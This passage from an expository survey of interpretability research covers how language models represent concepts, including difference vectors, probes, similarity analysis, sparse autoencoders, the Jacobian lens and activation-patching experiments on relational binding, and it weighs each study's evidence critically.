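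The vectors came from one dataset, in which impossible events break laws of physics and inconceivable ones involve an abstract noun, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. Lepori and colleagues then tested them on other datasets, where the impossible events included biological ones, such as being born with two wings, and the inconceivable ones had objects acting like people. Some pairs of test sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so a classifier that only counts words cannot tell them apart. In other pairs, the nonsensical sentence has the more fitting vocabulary. For example, a microscope funds scientific research in the nonsensical sentence, and a traveller funds it in the sensible one. In models with at least two billion weights, the vectors did reliably well on both kinds of pairs. Brown University's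 *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), a press release about the study, gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for separating improbable from impossible events, which are among the hardest to tell apart.

The probabilities that models give to sentences are much less reliable. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, found conditions under which every model they tested did worse than chance at ranking unlikely events above impossible ones. For example, models gave a higher probability to a car getting a parking ticket from a brake than to an alternative that was only unlikely. Two of the model families they tested, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, also appear in the Brown study. The findings are compatible because a sentence's probability also depends on other factors, such as how well its words go together. A model's activations can encode the difference between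 impossible and unlikely events even when its word predictions reflect the association between "car" and "brake".

Lepori and colleagues also compared the vectors with people's disagreements. They calculated each sentence's position along three difference vectors and fitted a regression that predicted what share of people would put it in each category. They left out one sentence at a time and predicted the answers for it. For Gemma 2 9B, the results for three sentences were:

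| Someone is about to... | People who said "possible" | Prediction from difference vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The difference vectors follow people's judgments from hours to years, while the sentence probabilities hardly change. Where people split evenly, the regression, which the researchers had fitted to people's answers, also assigned about 50%, though Lepori told the university that the models did. The result shows that the three positions contain enough information to predict human uncertainty, which is more than one would expect from a cue that only separates clear cases.

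What the vectors represent is less certain. Positions along the improbable–impossible vector correlated with how likely people found an event, but also with how easy it was to imagine and how grammatical the sentence was. Positions along the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated mainly with how easy a sentence was to picture. None of the other test datasets contains both impossible and inconceivable sentences, so that vector may simply detect abstract nouns such as "yesterday" and "sigh".

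### The same inference in six formats

Yuan and Su, who expressed modus ponens in English, French and symbols, applied the unseen-format test to reasoning. They used 18 concepts, from greatest common divisors to mental rotation. Each has three examples in six formats: English, Chinese, French, Python code, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps. They trained a probe on one format and tested it on another, for every pair of formats, in five models with 1.6 to 8 billion weights. The probes' average accuracy was 32.7% in the weakest model and 60.3% in the best, Mistral 7B, compared with 5.6% for random guessing.

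Some of this may come from cues that the formats share. The concepts belong to five domains, such as arithmetic and logic. A probe that detected only the domain, perhaps from the presence of digits, and picked one of its concepts at random would score 5/18, or 27.8%. The weakest model scores barely above that. Each test item is also a version of a training item with the same content, so a probe could match "rain" to "pleut" or detect the same two numbers. And the sample Python item for modus ponens defines a function called "modus_ponens", which gives away the answer if the model has learned the term. A stronger test would use new examples as well as a new format, and remove the concept names from the code.

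Yuan and Su also measured how the activations are organised overall, using representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA uses one table of how different the activations are for each pair of items, and a second table of how different the same items are according to a hypothesis, another model or a group of people. It then measures the correlation between the two tables. Because RSA only compares patterns of difference, it works even if one system represents each item with 4,096 numbers and the other with a single rating.

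In this case the second table contained 0 for two texts with the same concept and 1 for two texts with different concepts. Another table did the same for formats. The 324 texts form 52,326 pairs, but these are not independent, since each text belongs to 323 of them. Yuan and Su therefore shuffled the labels 1,000 times and found that a correlation as high as theirs almost never arose by chance. The correlation with the concept table peaked at 0.10 to 0.20, depending on the model, and the correlation with the format table peaked at 0.43 to 0.53. So a French syllogism is usually closer to another French text than to the same syllogism in symbols.

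The raw correlations, 0.20 for concept and 0.53 for format, overstate the contrast because their maximum possible values differ. The correlation uses ranks, and a table in which a fraction p of the entries are 0 can reach at most √(3p(1 − p)). Only 5.3% of the pairs share a concept, so even activations grouped perfectly by concept would score 0.39. For format, the fraction is 16.4% and the maximum is 0.64. Format still dominates in Mistral 7B, which reaches about four fifths of the maximum for format and about half for concept.

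A probe can identify the concept even though format affects the activations more, because training fits the probe to a direction that separates the concepts, while representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares activations across every dimension. In an invented two-dimensional example, modus ponens has the activation (10, 1) in English and (−10, 1) in symbols, and the syllogism has (10, −1) in English and (−10, −1) in symbols. The two English texts are 2 apart, but the two versions of modus ponens are 20 apart, so RSA shows the activations grouped mainly by format. A probe that uses only the second number still identifies the concept every time.

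Yuan and Su found something similar in real activations. They averaged the activations for each concept over all formats and kept the ten directions, out of 1,600 to 4,096, along which these averages differed most. Within those ten, the correlation with concept rose to between 0.32 and 0.37, close to the maximum, and the correlation with format fell to 0.12 or less. Some improvement was inevitable because they used the concept labels to choose the directions. But when they chose the directions using only nine of the concepts, probes still identified the concept of 29% to 36% of the texts about the other nine in the three models they list, well above chance.

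### Similarity in models and in people

RSA can also test whether a model arranges concepts as people do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reverse dictionary task. The model sees some example descriptions paired with their words, then reads a new description and has to supply the word. "Earth's natural satellite" and "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" should both produce "moon". The researchers took the activation just before the answer as the model's representation of the concept. Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words with two meanings, such as "bat".

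Llama 3 70B gave exactly the right word for 79.5% of descriptions after one example and 89.5% after 24. To check whether the model was just copying, Xu and colleagues included the description they were going to ask about among the examples, but paired it with a wrong label such as a random string. With no other examples, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it switched to the right word. The only exact match in the prompt had the wrong label, so the model was using the description's content and the pattern of the task.

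RSA showed that the arrangement of concepts hardly depended on which examples the model had seen. The arrangement after one example had a correlation of 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. Models whose arrangement was more like that of Llama 3 70B also did better on language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the arrangement improves performance, because bigger models with more training data would be expected to score higher on both measures.

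The comparison with people used two sets of judgments. In SimLex-999, people rate how similar two words are. The model's similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with these ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older system with one fixed vector per word. In the other test, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted the choice 52.4% of the time, compared with 43.5% for FastText and 33.3% for guessing. So the concepts the model forms while reading definitions are arranged more like human concepts than FastText's vectors are, though the model failed to predict nearly half of the odd-one-out choices.

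Similarity alone doesn't show whether a model represents hierarchy, because word co-occurrence can produce the same pattern. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park and colleagues (2024) derived a more specific prediction. If a model represents "mammal" as "animal" plus something extra, the step from the animal vector to the mammal vector should be perpendicular to the animal vector, because going from "animal" to "mammal" shouldn't make a text any more or less about animals. With invented numbers, "animal" might be (2, 0), "mammal" (2, 1) and "bird" (2, −1). They tested more than 900 WordNet concepts in Gemma and Llama 3 models, using the vectors the models use to score output words, and found that the geometry largely fit the prediction.

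However, this geometry can also arise without any knowledge of animals. Suppose "dog", "cat", "robin" and "wren" have four perpendicular vectors of length 1, so the model treats them as unrelated. Averaging all four to represent "animal" gives (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and averaging the first two to represent "mammal" gives (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between them is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with the animal vector is 0. The researcher's nested word lists produce this right angle. High-dimensional spaces have room for many nearly perpendicular vectors, so the result is stronger evidence if it disappears when someone shuffles the word vectors, or if the animal vector also works for animals that were not on the list.

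Shani and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared models with classic experiments on human categories. When they grouped words by the models' vectors, the groups matched broad human categories such as birds and furniture well above chance. The vectors agreed much less with people on which members were typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. A few broad groups are simple to store but lose this kind of detail. By the paper's measure of how compactly a grouping captures the items, the models' groups were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues interpret this as a preference for compression in models and for nuance in people. An efficient grouping isn't necessarily worse, though, and people use categories for more than storing words.

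### What comes to mind

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a much bigger difference between models and people. It repeated two psychology experiments on 21 models. In the first, the model gets an abstract noun such as "justice" and lists four properties or situations associated with it. A coder sorts each answer into one of four types: perception and movement, emotion and inner states, social life, or mere word association. For each type, the paper calculated the correlation r between models and people across 293 nouns. A high r for emotion, for example, means that models tend to list emotions for the same nouns as people do.

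No model exceeded an average r of 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. In the second experiment, which used different words and types, the best models reached 0.33 and people reached 0.91. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. Overall, they mentioned perception and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

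The figure of 0.97 compares the averages of two groups, which smooths out individual differences, so a single person would agree less well with the group. Each model answered ten times, but ten answers from one model may be more like ten answers from one person than answers from ten people. This could account for part of the gap, though how much is unclear. The coding is a less likely cause. The main coder was a language model, but when people recoded the answers of three models, the average r changed by only 0.014.

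Chlapanis and colleagues then asked the same models to rate 751 nouns from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at an average r of 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. So the models can rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, but emotion plays a smaller part when they list free associations. People can show the same difference. A lawyer may answer "court" when asked what "justice" brings to mind, and still rate "justice" as highly emotional.

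This also helps explain why Xu and colleagues found a close match. Deciding whether two words are similar is more like giving a rating than listing associations, because the question determines which knowledge is relevant. Coarse knowledge can also be enough to compare similarity correctly. Given a robin, a penguin and a hammer, any system that separates birds from tools will pick the hammer as the odd one out. It will do so even if it treats robins and penguins as equally typical birds, which would make it do badly on Shani and colleagues' comparison of typicality.

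The gap in free association doesn't show that the models lack the information internally either. In two Gemma 3 models, Chlapanis and colleagues found features whose strength followed people's ratings with an r of 0.6 to 0.8 for most dimensions. They chose the best match from a pool of candidates, so the correlations are somewhat higher than they would be on new words. Even so, the features were measurable while the models were being prompted to list properties, the same kind of task in which their answers differed from people's. The models may therefore carry information about the emotional side of "justice" while they write about courts and laws.

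## Features found without labels

A probe can find only what a researcher has labelled. Raimondi and Gabbrielli used probes to look for the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy because their questions were already sorted into those levels. If a model sorts questions in some other way, these probes won't reveal it. Some researchers therefore start from unlabelled activations, search for the directions that best account for them, and then work out what each direction represents.

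### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It relies on the idea of superposition. If every activation is a sum of a few directions from a much larger set, a network that sees enough activations may be able to recover the set. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a large amount of ordinary text through the model and record the activation x of each token at one layer.
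2. Compute a strength for each feature i in the dictionary: f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i).
3. Multiply each feature's direction d_i by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant vector b: x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i.
4. Use gradient descent to adjust the vectors and constants so that the average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖ is as small as possible.
5. For each feature, collect the texts on which it is strongest, and have a person or a language model describe what they have in common.

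In step 4, the first term is the error in reconstructing the activation, and the second is a penalty on every active feature, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖d_i‖, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by combining tiny strengths with very long directions.

The earlier example of three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows what the penalty does. The directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and the activation is (2, 0). Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 reproduce it exactly. So do strengths of 3, 1 and 1, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so training favours the one with a single feature. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly understate the feature, because lowering the strength from 2 to 1.95 adds 0.0025 in error but reduces the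 penalty by 0.005. The SAE leaves out any property whose strength is below 0.05.

### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

SAEs first worked on very small models, and it was unclear whether they would work on large ones. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model Anthropic had released that March. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left about 12 million that were.

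Some features responded to particular things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Others were more abstract. One responded to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and the researchers labelled it "transit infrastructure". Another responded to mistakes in code. It was active at the misspelt variable "rihgt" in three programming languages but not at the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active at a division by zero, which involves no misspelling.

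A feature for addition is the best example of a concept that doesn't depend on wording. It was active at the function name "bar" when the code defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplied them. In a harder test, two programs each contained one function that added and one that multiplied, and differed only in which one "bar" called. The feature was active only when "bar" called the function that added, so it wasn't just responding to a plus sign somewhere in the text.

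Templeton and colleagues tested four features for specificity, meaning whether a feature is active only where its concept is present. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 cases per feature from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). The cases where a feature was most active all matched its label well, but those where it was less active matched less well. The transit feature was weakly active on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for which parts. The researchers had picked these four features for their straightforward meanings, so the ratings are weak evidence about a typical feature.

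Sensitivity, meaning whether a feature is active wherever its concept is present, was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. The researchers made only a basic check, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. In each language, the bridge feature was the most active on average.

Steering tests whether a feature affects the model's output by fixing the feature at a chosen value while the model runs. With the code-error feature at three times its normal maximum, the model output an error for correct code. With the feature at minus five times its maximum, the model was given faulty code and output the result the code would have produced without the bug. With the addition feature at five times its maximum, the model was given a function that multiplied 1 by 2, and it output 3 with an explanation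 that the function returned the sum.

As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, results at such extreme values don't show how much later layers rely on a feature in ordinary use. There is some evidence that they rely on the addition feature, which was among the ten features with the largest estimated influence when the model processed code that actually performed addition. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they lacked rigorous ways to evaluate whether features faithfully capture a model's computations.

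### When the label is wrong

Specificity ratings can miss a label that is too broad, because the rater sees only texts on which the feature is active. If a feature labelled "animals" responded only to dogs, every text the rater saw would be about an animal, and the label would get the highest rating. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that many features may represent something narrower than their labels suggest, and that this is harder to detect for abstract features.

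The transit feature may be an example. The excerpts the researchers print for it all mention a bridge, a tunnel or an aqueduct, and two of them describe a "choke point". A label such as "passage from one side to the other" would fit these excerpts, and would fit wormholes and through-holes better than "transit infrastructure" does. Testing the feature on texts about bus shelters and ticket machines could help decide between the two labels, since these texts concern transit but not passages. Steering doesn't decide between them, because the steered model mentioned a bridge, which fits both labels.

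### Splitting and absorption

SAEs can also go wrong before anyone labels their features. Beckmann and Queloz list two such problems, splitting and absorption. In splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several narrower ones, such as one for each kind of animal. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where the general feature should be active.

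The sparsity penalty can cause absorption. Suppose that any text about an animal adds (1, 0) to the activation and that a text about a dog also adds (0, 1), for a total of (1, 1). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) for "animal" and (0, 1) for "dog" needs both features at strength 1 for a dog text, so their strengths sum to 2. If the direction for "dog" is instead (0.71, 0.71), that feature alone reproduces the activation at a strength of 1.41. The second dictionary has a smaller penalty, so training favours it. Its "animal" feature is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

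This is a serious problem for research on hierarchy, because every instance of a specific concept is also an instance of a more general one. An SAE without a feature for all animals doesn't show that the model lacks the concept. In the example, a probe that reads along (1, 0) still detects every animal, including dogs. Beckmann and Queloz cite several proposed fixes. However, both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so reconstruction can't show which one matches the way the model uses "dog". To find out, researchers need to know how later layers respond.

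### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether an SAE can find features that look meaningful in a network that has learned nothing. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of similar size.

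The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE to score. A Llama model with 70 billion weights described each feature from example texts, then used its description to judge whether the feature was active on the highlighted words in other texts. The AUROC scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. Scores stayed close to chance only in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

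The control result may arise because even a random network gives the word "bridge" much the same vector each time. An SAE can find that vector, and "the word bridge" correctly describes it. Text consists of many words that each occur rarely, which is the kind of structure SAEs are designed to find, and random layers may preserve it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy models that random layers can add such structure, but they leave open which effect matters more.

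Heap and colleagues did find one clear difference between trained and random networks, in how widely a feature's activity was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers contain more abstract features, while features in random networks remained tied to one or a few tokens. They therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and they cite earlier work on chess in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, needn't correspond to rare items in the input.

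The experiment refutes the argument that a model must have learned concepts because its features are easy to describe. It counts against a particular feature only if a random network could pass the same tests. A random network could easily have a feature for the word "bridge", but it is much less likely to have one that responds to "bar" only when "bar" calls a function that adds. It could not pass a steering test, because its output is noise even without steering. If the transit feature has no counterpart in a random network, then training produced it, but it may still stand for passages rather than transit.

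### Concepts and single neurons

SAEs would be unnecessary if a network's neurons, the individual numbers inside its multi-layer perceptrons, already corresponded to concepts. Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from their smallest SAE with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Neurons were also harder to describe than features and typically responded in several unrelated contexts.

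A neuron can respond to several concepts without superposition, as Chan (2024) explains in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents "cat" as (1, 1) and "tax" as (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as concepts and represents them along perpendicular directions, which just don't line up with the neurons.

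More recent work suggests that neurons are more useful than they seemed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and use these neurons to trace how a model arrives at an output. This is compatible with the findings on Claude 3 Sonnet, since a computation may involve only a few neurons even if each is hard to describe.

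A neuron may also respond to two concepts without representing both in the same text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., 2026) found that the neurons that matter most for a concept also respond to others, but mostly at different levels of activity. For example, a neuron might be weakly active for legal terms and strongly active for sports. Changing a neuron only within one concept's range of activity damaged other concepts much less than switching off the whole neuron. But the model doesn't necessarily use the ranges that an experimenter can pick out. The next step in the network multiplies the neuron's value by a fixed weight, so the model would need some further threshold to treat weak and strong activity as different concepts.

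### Concepts a model is poised to put into words

The label on an SAE feature or a neuron describes the texts that activate it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) instead labels directions by the words each direction makes the model more likely to write. The researchers work at Anthropic and studied its models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They repeated key experiments on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and some on Opus 4.6.

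Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts from a small change to an activation at one layer. Calculus gives the resulting change in the final-layer vectors, both at the same token and at every later one. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 texts gives one matrix J per layer. For an activation h, the lens is then

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

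where norm, W and softmax are the steps by which the model normally turns its final vector into a probability for every token. The tokens at the top of the list are the ones that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later.

Averaging separates a general tendency from effects that depend on context. Suppose a push along one direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in a geography text and lowers it by 2 in a wine list. The average is 0, so the lens doesn't associate that direction with "France". It would associate "France" with a direction that raises the score by 1 in both texts.

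Each token in the vocabulary gets its own direction, so the vocabulary serves as a ready-made dictionary, but the basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token to name. Gurnee and colleagues define "J-space" as everything that can be built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive coefficients. The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in the activations.

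The lens can reveal concepts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. For the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it showed "spider" in the intermediate layers. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activations, changing nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Haiku 4.5 and 70% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

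J-lens directions affect the model's words by definition, so it's no surprise that swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changes which sport a model names when asked. The spider experiment is more informative because the model never writes "spider" or "ant". Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. If the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

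Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They built a vector for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied it in different ways and subtracting the average over all concepts. Only about 10% to 15% of this vector's variance lay in the J-space, but swapping that part alone produced the new answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. When they swapped the rest while holding the J-space fixed, the rate fell from 28% to 6%. This is strong evidence that the model reaches these answers through the J-space. The vector may also contain accidental properties of the prompts, so the result doesn't show that 85% to 90% of the concept lies outside the J-space.

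### What is available for flexible use

A model should be able to use a general concept in many tasks. Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, using the same swap each time, and the model gave China's answers. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens.

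Other experiments fit the hypothesis that a model uses a representation in only some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model then said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results for eight passages followed this pattern. The lens showed "Spanish" in all these tasks, so its presence didn't establish whether the model was using it. The model must also carry information about the language in some other form, or it could not have continued in Spanish.

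Grammatical concepts can be missing from the J-space until the model is asked about them. When the model had to continue a passage that required an adjective next, it produced one, but "adjective" did not appear in the lens. When it was asked for the next word's part of speech instead, "adjective" appeared while the model was reading the same passage. So the lens can't provide a complete list of a model's concepts, even of those with one-word names.

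The J-space also has limited capacity. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present in the lens at any point. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all of them were present after the first few items, including those it had not read yet. They disappeared within a few words when the list moved to another category. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represents the category through its members. Simple association may contribute, since "shark" alone brought up "whale" and "ocean", but the speed with which the words disappeared suggests that the model tracks the current category.

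Finally, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell to nearly zero. Anthropic wrote in its summary for general readers that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". This is too strong, because although performance on analogies fell sharply, the model could still pick the odd one out from a set, which also seems to require a grasp of categories. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

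No outside group can repeat the interventions on Claude's activations, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. Anthropic did invite outside commentary (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory of a "global workspace" in the brain that inspired the study. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they write that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with one of its authors, partly in response to their queries. This exchange is closer to peer review than to replication. The lens also works on models whose weights are public, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them.

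## Changing internal states and watching the output

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the model runs and compare the output with what the model would otherwise have written. Examples include swapping "spider" for "ant" in Claude and fixing the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Researchers need these experiments to find out whether a model uses the information in its activations, and they have two basic ways to intervene.

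### Replacing an activation or adding a direction

One method, activation patching, replaces an activation with one from another run. Suppose a model given "The keys on the table" assigns a much higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. The experimenter runs the model on "The key on the table" and records the activation at "key" at some layer. The experimenter then reruns the plural sentence, replaces the activation at "keys" in that layer with the recorded one, and lets the model compute the rest as usual. If "is" now has the higher probability, the activation at that token and layer passes on whether the subject is plural. Nothing else about the subject can explain the change, because the two sentences differ only in number.

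The other way is steering, which adds a direction to the activation:

h' = h + αv.

Here h is the original activation, v is the direction and α sets the strength. Researchers often compute v by subtracting the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones. Steering lets them try many strengths, but a large α can produce an activation unlike any the model computes by itself.

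A change in the output proves little on its own, because almost any large disturbance to a model's internal state will change what it writes. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment with a random vector of the same length. If adding the plural vector makes "are" much more likely and adding the random one hardly changes its probability, the effect depends on the vector's direction and not just its size.

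The random-direction control is easy to pass because a random push barely moves the activation along any direction the model uses. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has only about 1/64 of its length along any particular direction, so a random push of length 10 moves the activation by about 0.16 along the plural direction, and by about as little along any other. A harder control pushes along a direction the model uses for something else, such as tense. Pushing along the tense direction should change "is" to "was", while pushing along the plural direction should change it to "are".

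If an intervention passes such controls, later layers respond to the state as the hypothesis predicts. Those layers may still work without it, or may not use it at its normal strength. A null result is harder to interpret. The experimenter may have chosen the wrong direction, or attention may already have copied the subject's number from "keys" to "table" by the layer where the change happens. The model may also keep the information in two places, so that changing one has no effect.

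### The swapped "Eve"

Qin and colleagues replaced a token's activations at every layer at once, so they didn't have to choose a layer. In their main experiment, the model read "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." They also ran the model on a text with the same structure but different names, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona." They then replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those from the first "Eve", held all the other activations for the two sentences fixed, and asked the model about the family.

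The experiment tests two hypotheses about how the model stores a relation from a text it has just read:

- **Attribute tagging:** The model stores the relation as a property of one of the people. The activation at "Eve" would contain something like "has mother Daisy". After the swap, the model should answer that Eve's mother is Daisy.
- **Binding:** The model has an abstract record of the relation, with a slot for each person, and attaches names to the slots. The activation at "Eve" would contain only the name and the slot. After the swap, Eve should take over Beth's slot, and the model should answer that Eve's mother is Alice.

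The models answered as the binding hypothesis predicts. When asked who Eve's mother was, Gemma 3 27B named Alice, although neither text had mentioned Alice and Eve together. The swap barely raised the probability of the answer "Daisy". The researchers ran 50 trials per question and drew new names for each.

The models also treated Carol as Eve's daughter, even though the activations for the second sentence still came from "Beth has daughter Carol". Neither hypothesis had predicted this. The models still treated Carol as Alice's granddaughter. When Gemma had to name Alice's daughter, it split its probability between Beth and Eve.

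These answers rule out two simpler explanations. The first is that the activations only recorded the order of the words. In that case, the model would have had "Alice has daughter Eve. Beth has daughter Carol", and nothing would have connected Eve to Carol. The second is that the model stored two separate mother–daughter records that shared only the name "Beth", which fails for the same reason. The model behaved as if it had one structure with three slots, with both Beth and Eve in the middle one. In two further experiments, exchanging the position information of the first two names hardly changed the answers.

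The study covered 14 settings: family trees, comparisons of properties such as age, height and location, networks of genes or neurons that activate or inhibit one another, and equivalence between propositions or variables. It used 11 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights. The "Eve" result held in every setting and model, provided the model could do the task.

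That condition matters because the experiment uses the model to read the altered activations. If a model guesses when nobody has touched its activations, its guesses after a swap reveal nothing about slots. For example, the models didn't reliably answer "Unknown" when told that Alice is taller than Beth and Beth is shorter than Carol, so a swap that changes their answer to such a question is hard to interpret. Reliable answers required roughly ten billion weights, so the study reveals little about whether the smaller models have the same structure. They might have it but fail to use it, which an experiment that depends on correct answers could not detect.

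### Exchanging roles by arithmetic

If names and slots are separate, the next question is how the model combines them in one activation. Qin and colleagues tested the simplest possibility, addition. For a name n in slot s, the activation would be

a(n, s) ≈ φ_name(n) + φ_slot(s),

where φ_name(n) depends only on the name and φ_slot(s) only on the slot. It follows that moving from slot 1 to slot 3 changes the activation by the same amount for everyone:

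δ = a(n, s₃) − a(n, s₁) ≈ φ_slot(s₃) − φ_slot(s₁).

The researchers call δ a role-swap vector. They estimated it from two texts, one in which Daisy is the grandmother and one in which she is the granddaughter, by subtracting the activation at "Daisy" in one text from the activation at "Daisy" in the other. Then, in the text about the original family, they added δ to the activation at "Alice" and subtracted it from the one at "Carol".

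A two-dimensional example shows what should happen. Suppose the names Alice, Carol and Daisy contribute (3, 0), (5, 0) and (4, 0), the grandmother slot contributes (0, 2) and the granddaughter slot contributes (0, −1). Daisy's activation is (4, 2) as the grandmother and (4, −1) as the granddaughter, so δ is (0, −3). Adding δ to Alice's activation as the grandmother, (3, 2), gives (3, −1), her activation as the granddaughter. Subtracting δ from Carol's activation as the granddaughter, (5, −1), gives (5, 2), her activation as the grandmother.

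The models answered as if Alice and Carol had exchanged roles, and the same happened in most settings and models. This is better evidence for an abstract role than a successful probe, because a vector taken from a different person in a different text changed the answers to questions about unrelated people. The exceptions were all in comparisons such as height and speed. The researchers suspect that tokens after the names carry copies of the original information, which would conflict with the altered activations.

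### Links between pairs or one map

A model could store family relationships as separate links, one for each stated pair, and combine them only when a question requires it. Or it could place everyone in one coordinate system while reading, for instance by assigning Alice to generation 0, Beth to 1 and Carol to 2. With the second method, it could answer a question about Alice and Carol by comparing their numbers, without going through Beth.

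To distinguish these possibilities, Qin and colleagues used a second text that differs only in its first relation: "Alice has mother Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." This makes Carol Alice's sister instead of her granddaughter. In the second sentence of the original, they replaced the activations from "has daughter" up to "Carol" with those for the same words in the new text. If those activations contain only the link between Beth and Carol, the swap should change nothing, because that link is the same in both texts, and the model should still treat Carol as Alice's granddaughter. If they contain Carol's place in the whole family, the swap should also transfer her new generation, and the model should treat her as Alice's sister.

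In most cases Carol remained the granddaughter, so the models seem to store relations mainly as links between pairs. The exceptions were mostly in family trees. When the researchers swapped the roles of the two texts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions as links would predict and others as coordinates would, even though the activations were identical. So one model can contain both kinds of information, and the researchers don't know what determines which one it uses.

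If a model works out "grandmother" only after reading the question, a probe for that relation in the activations at "Carol" could fail even though the model answers every question correctly. The failure would show only that the model had not yet combined the links.

### A one-way false memory

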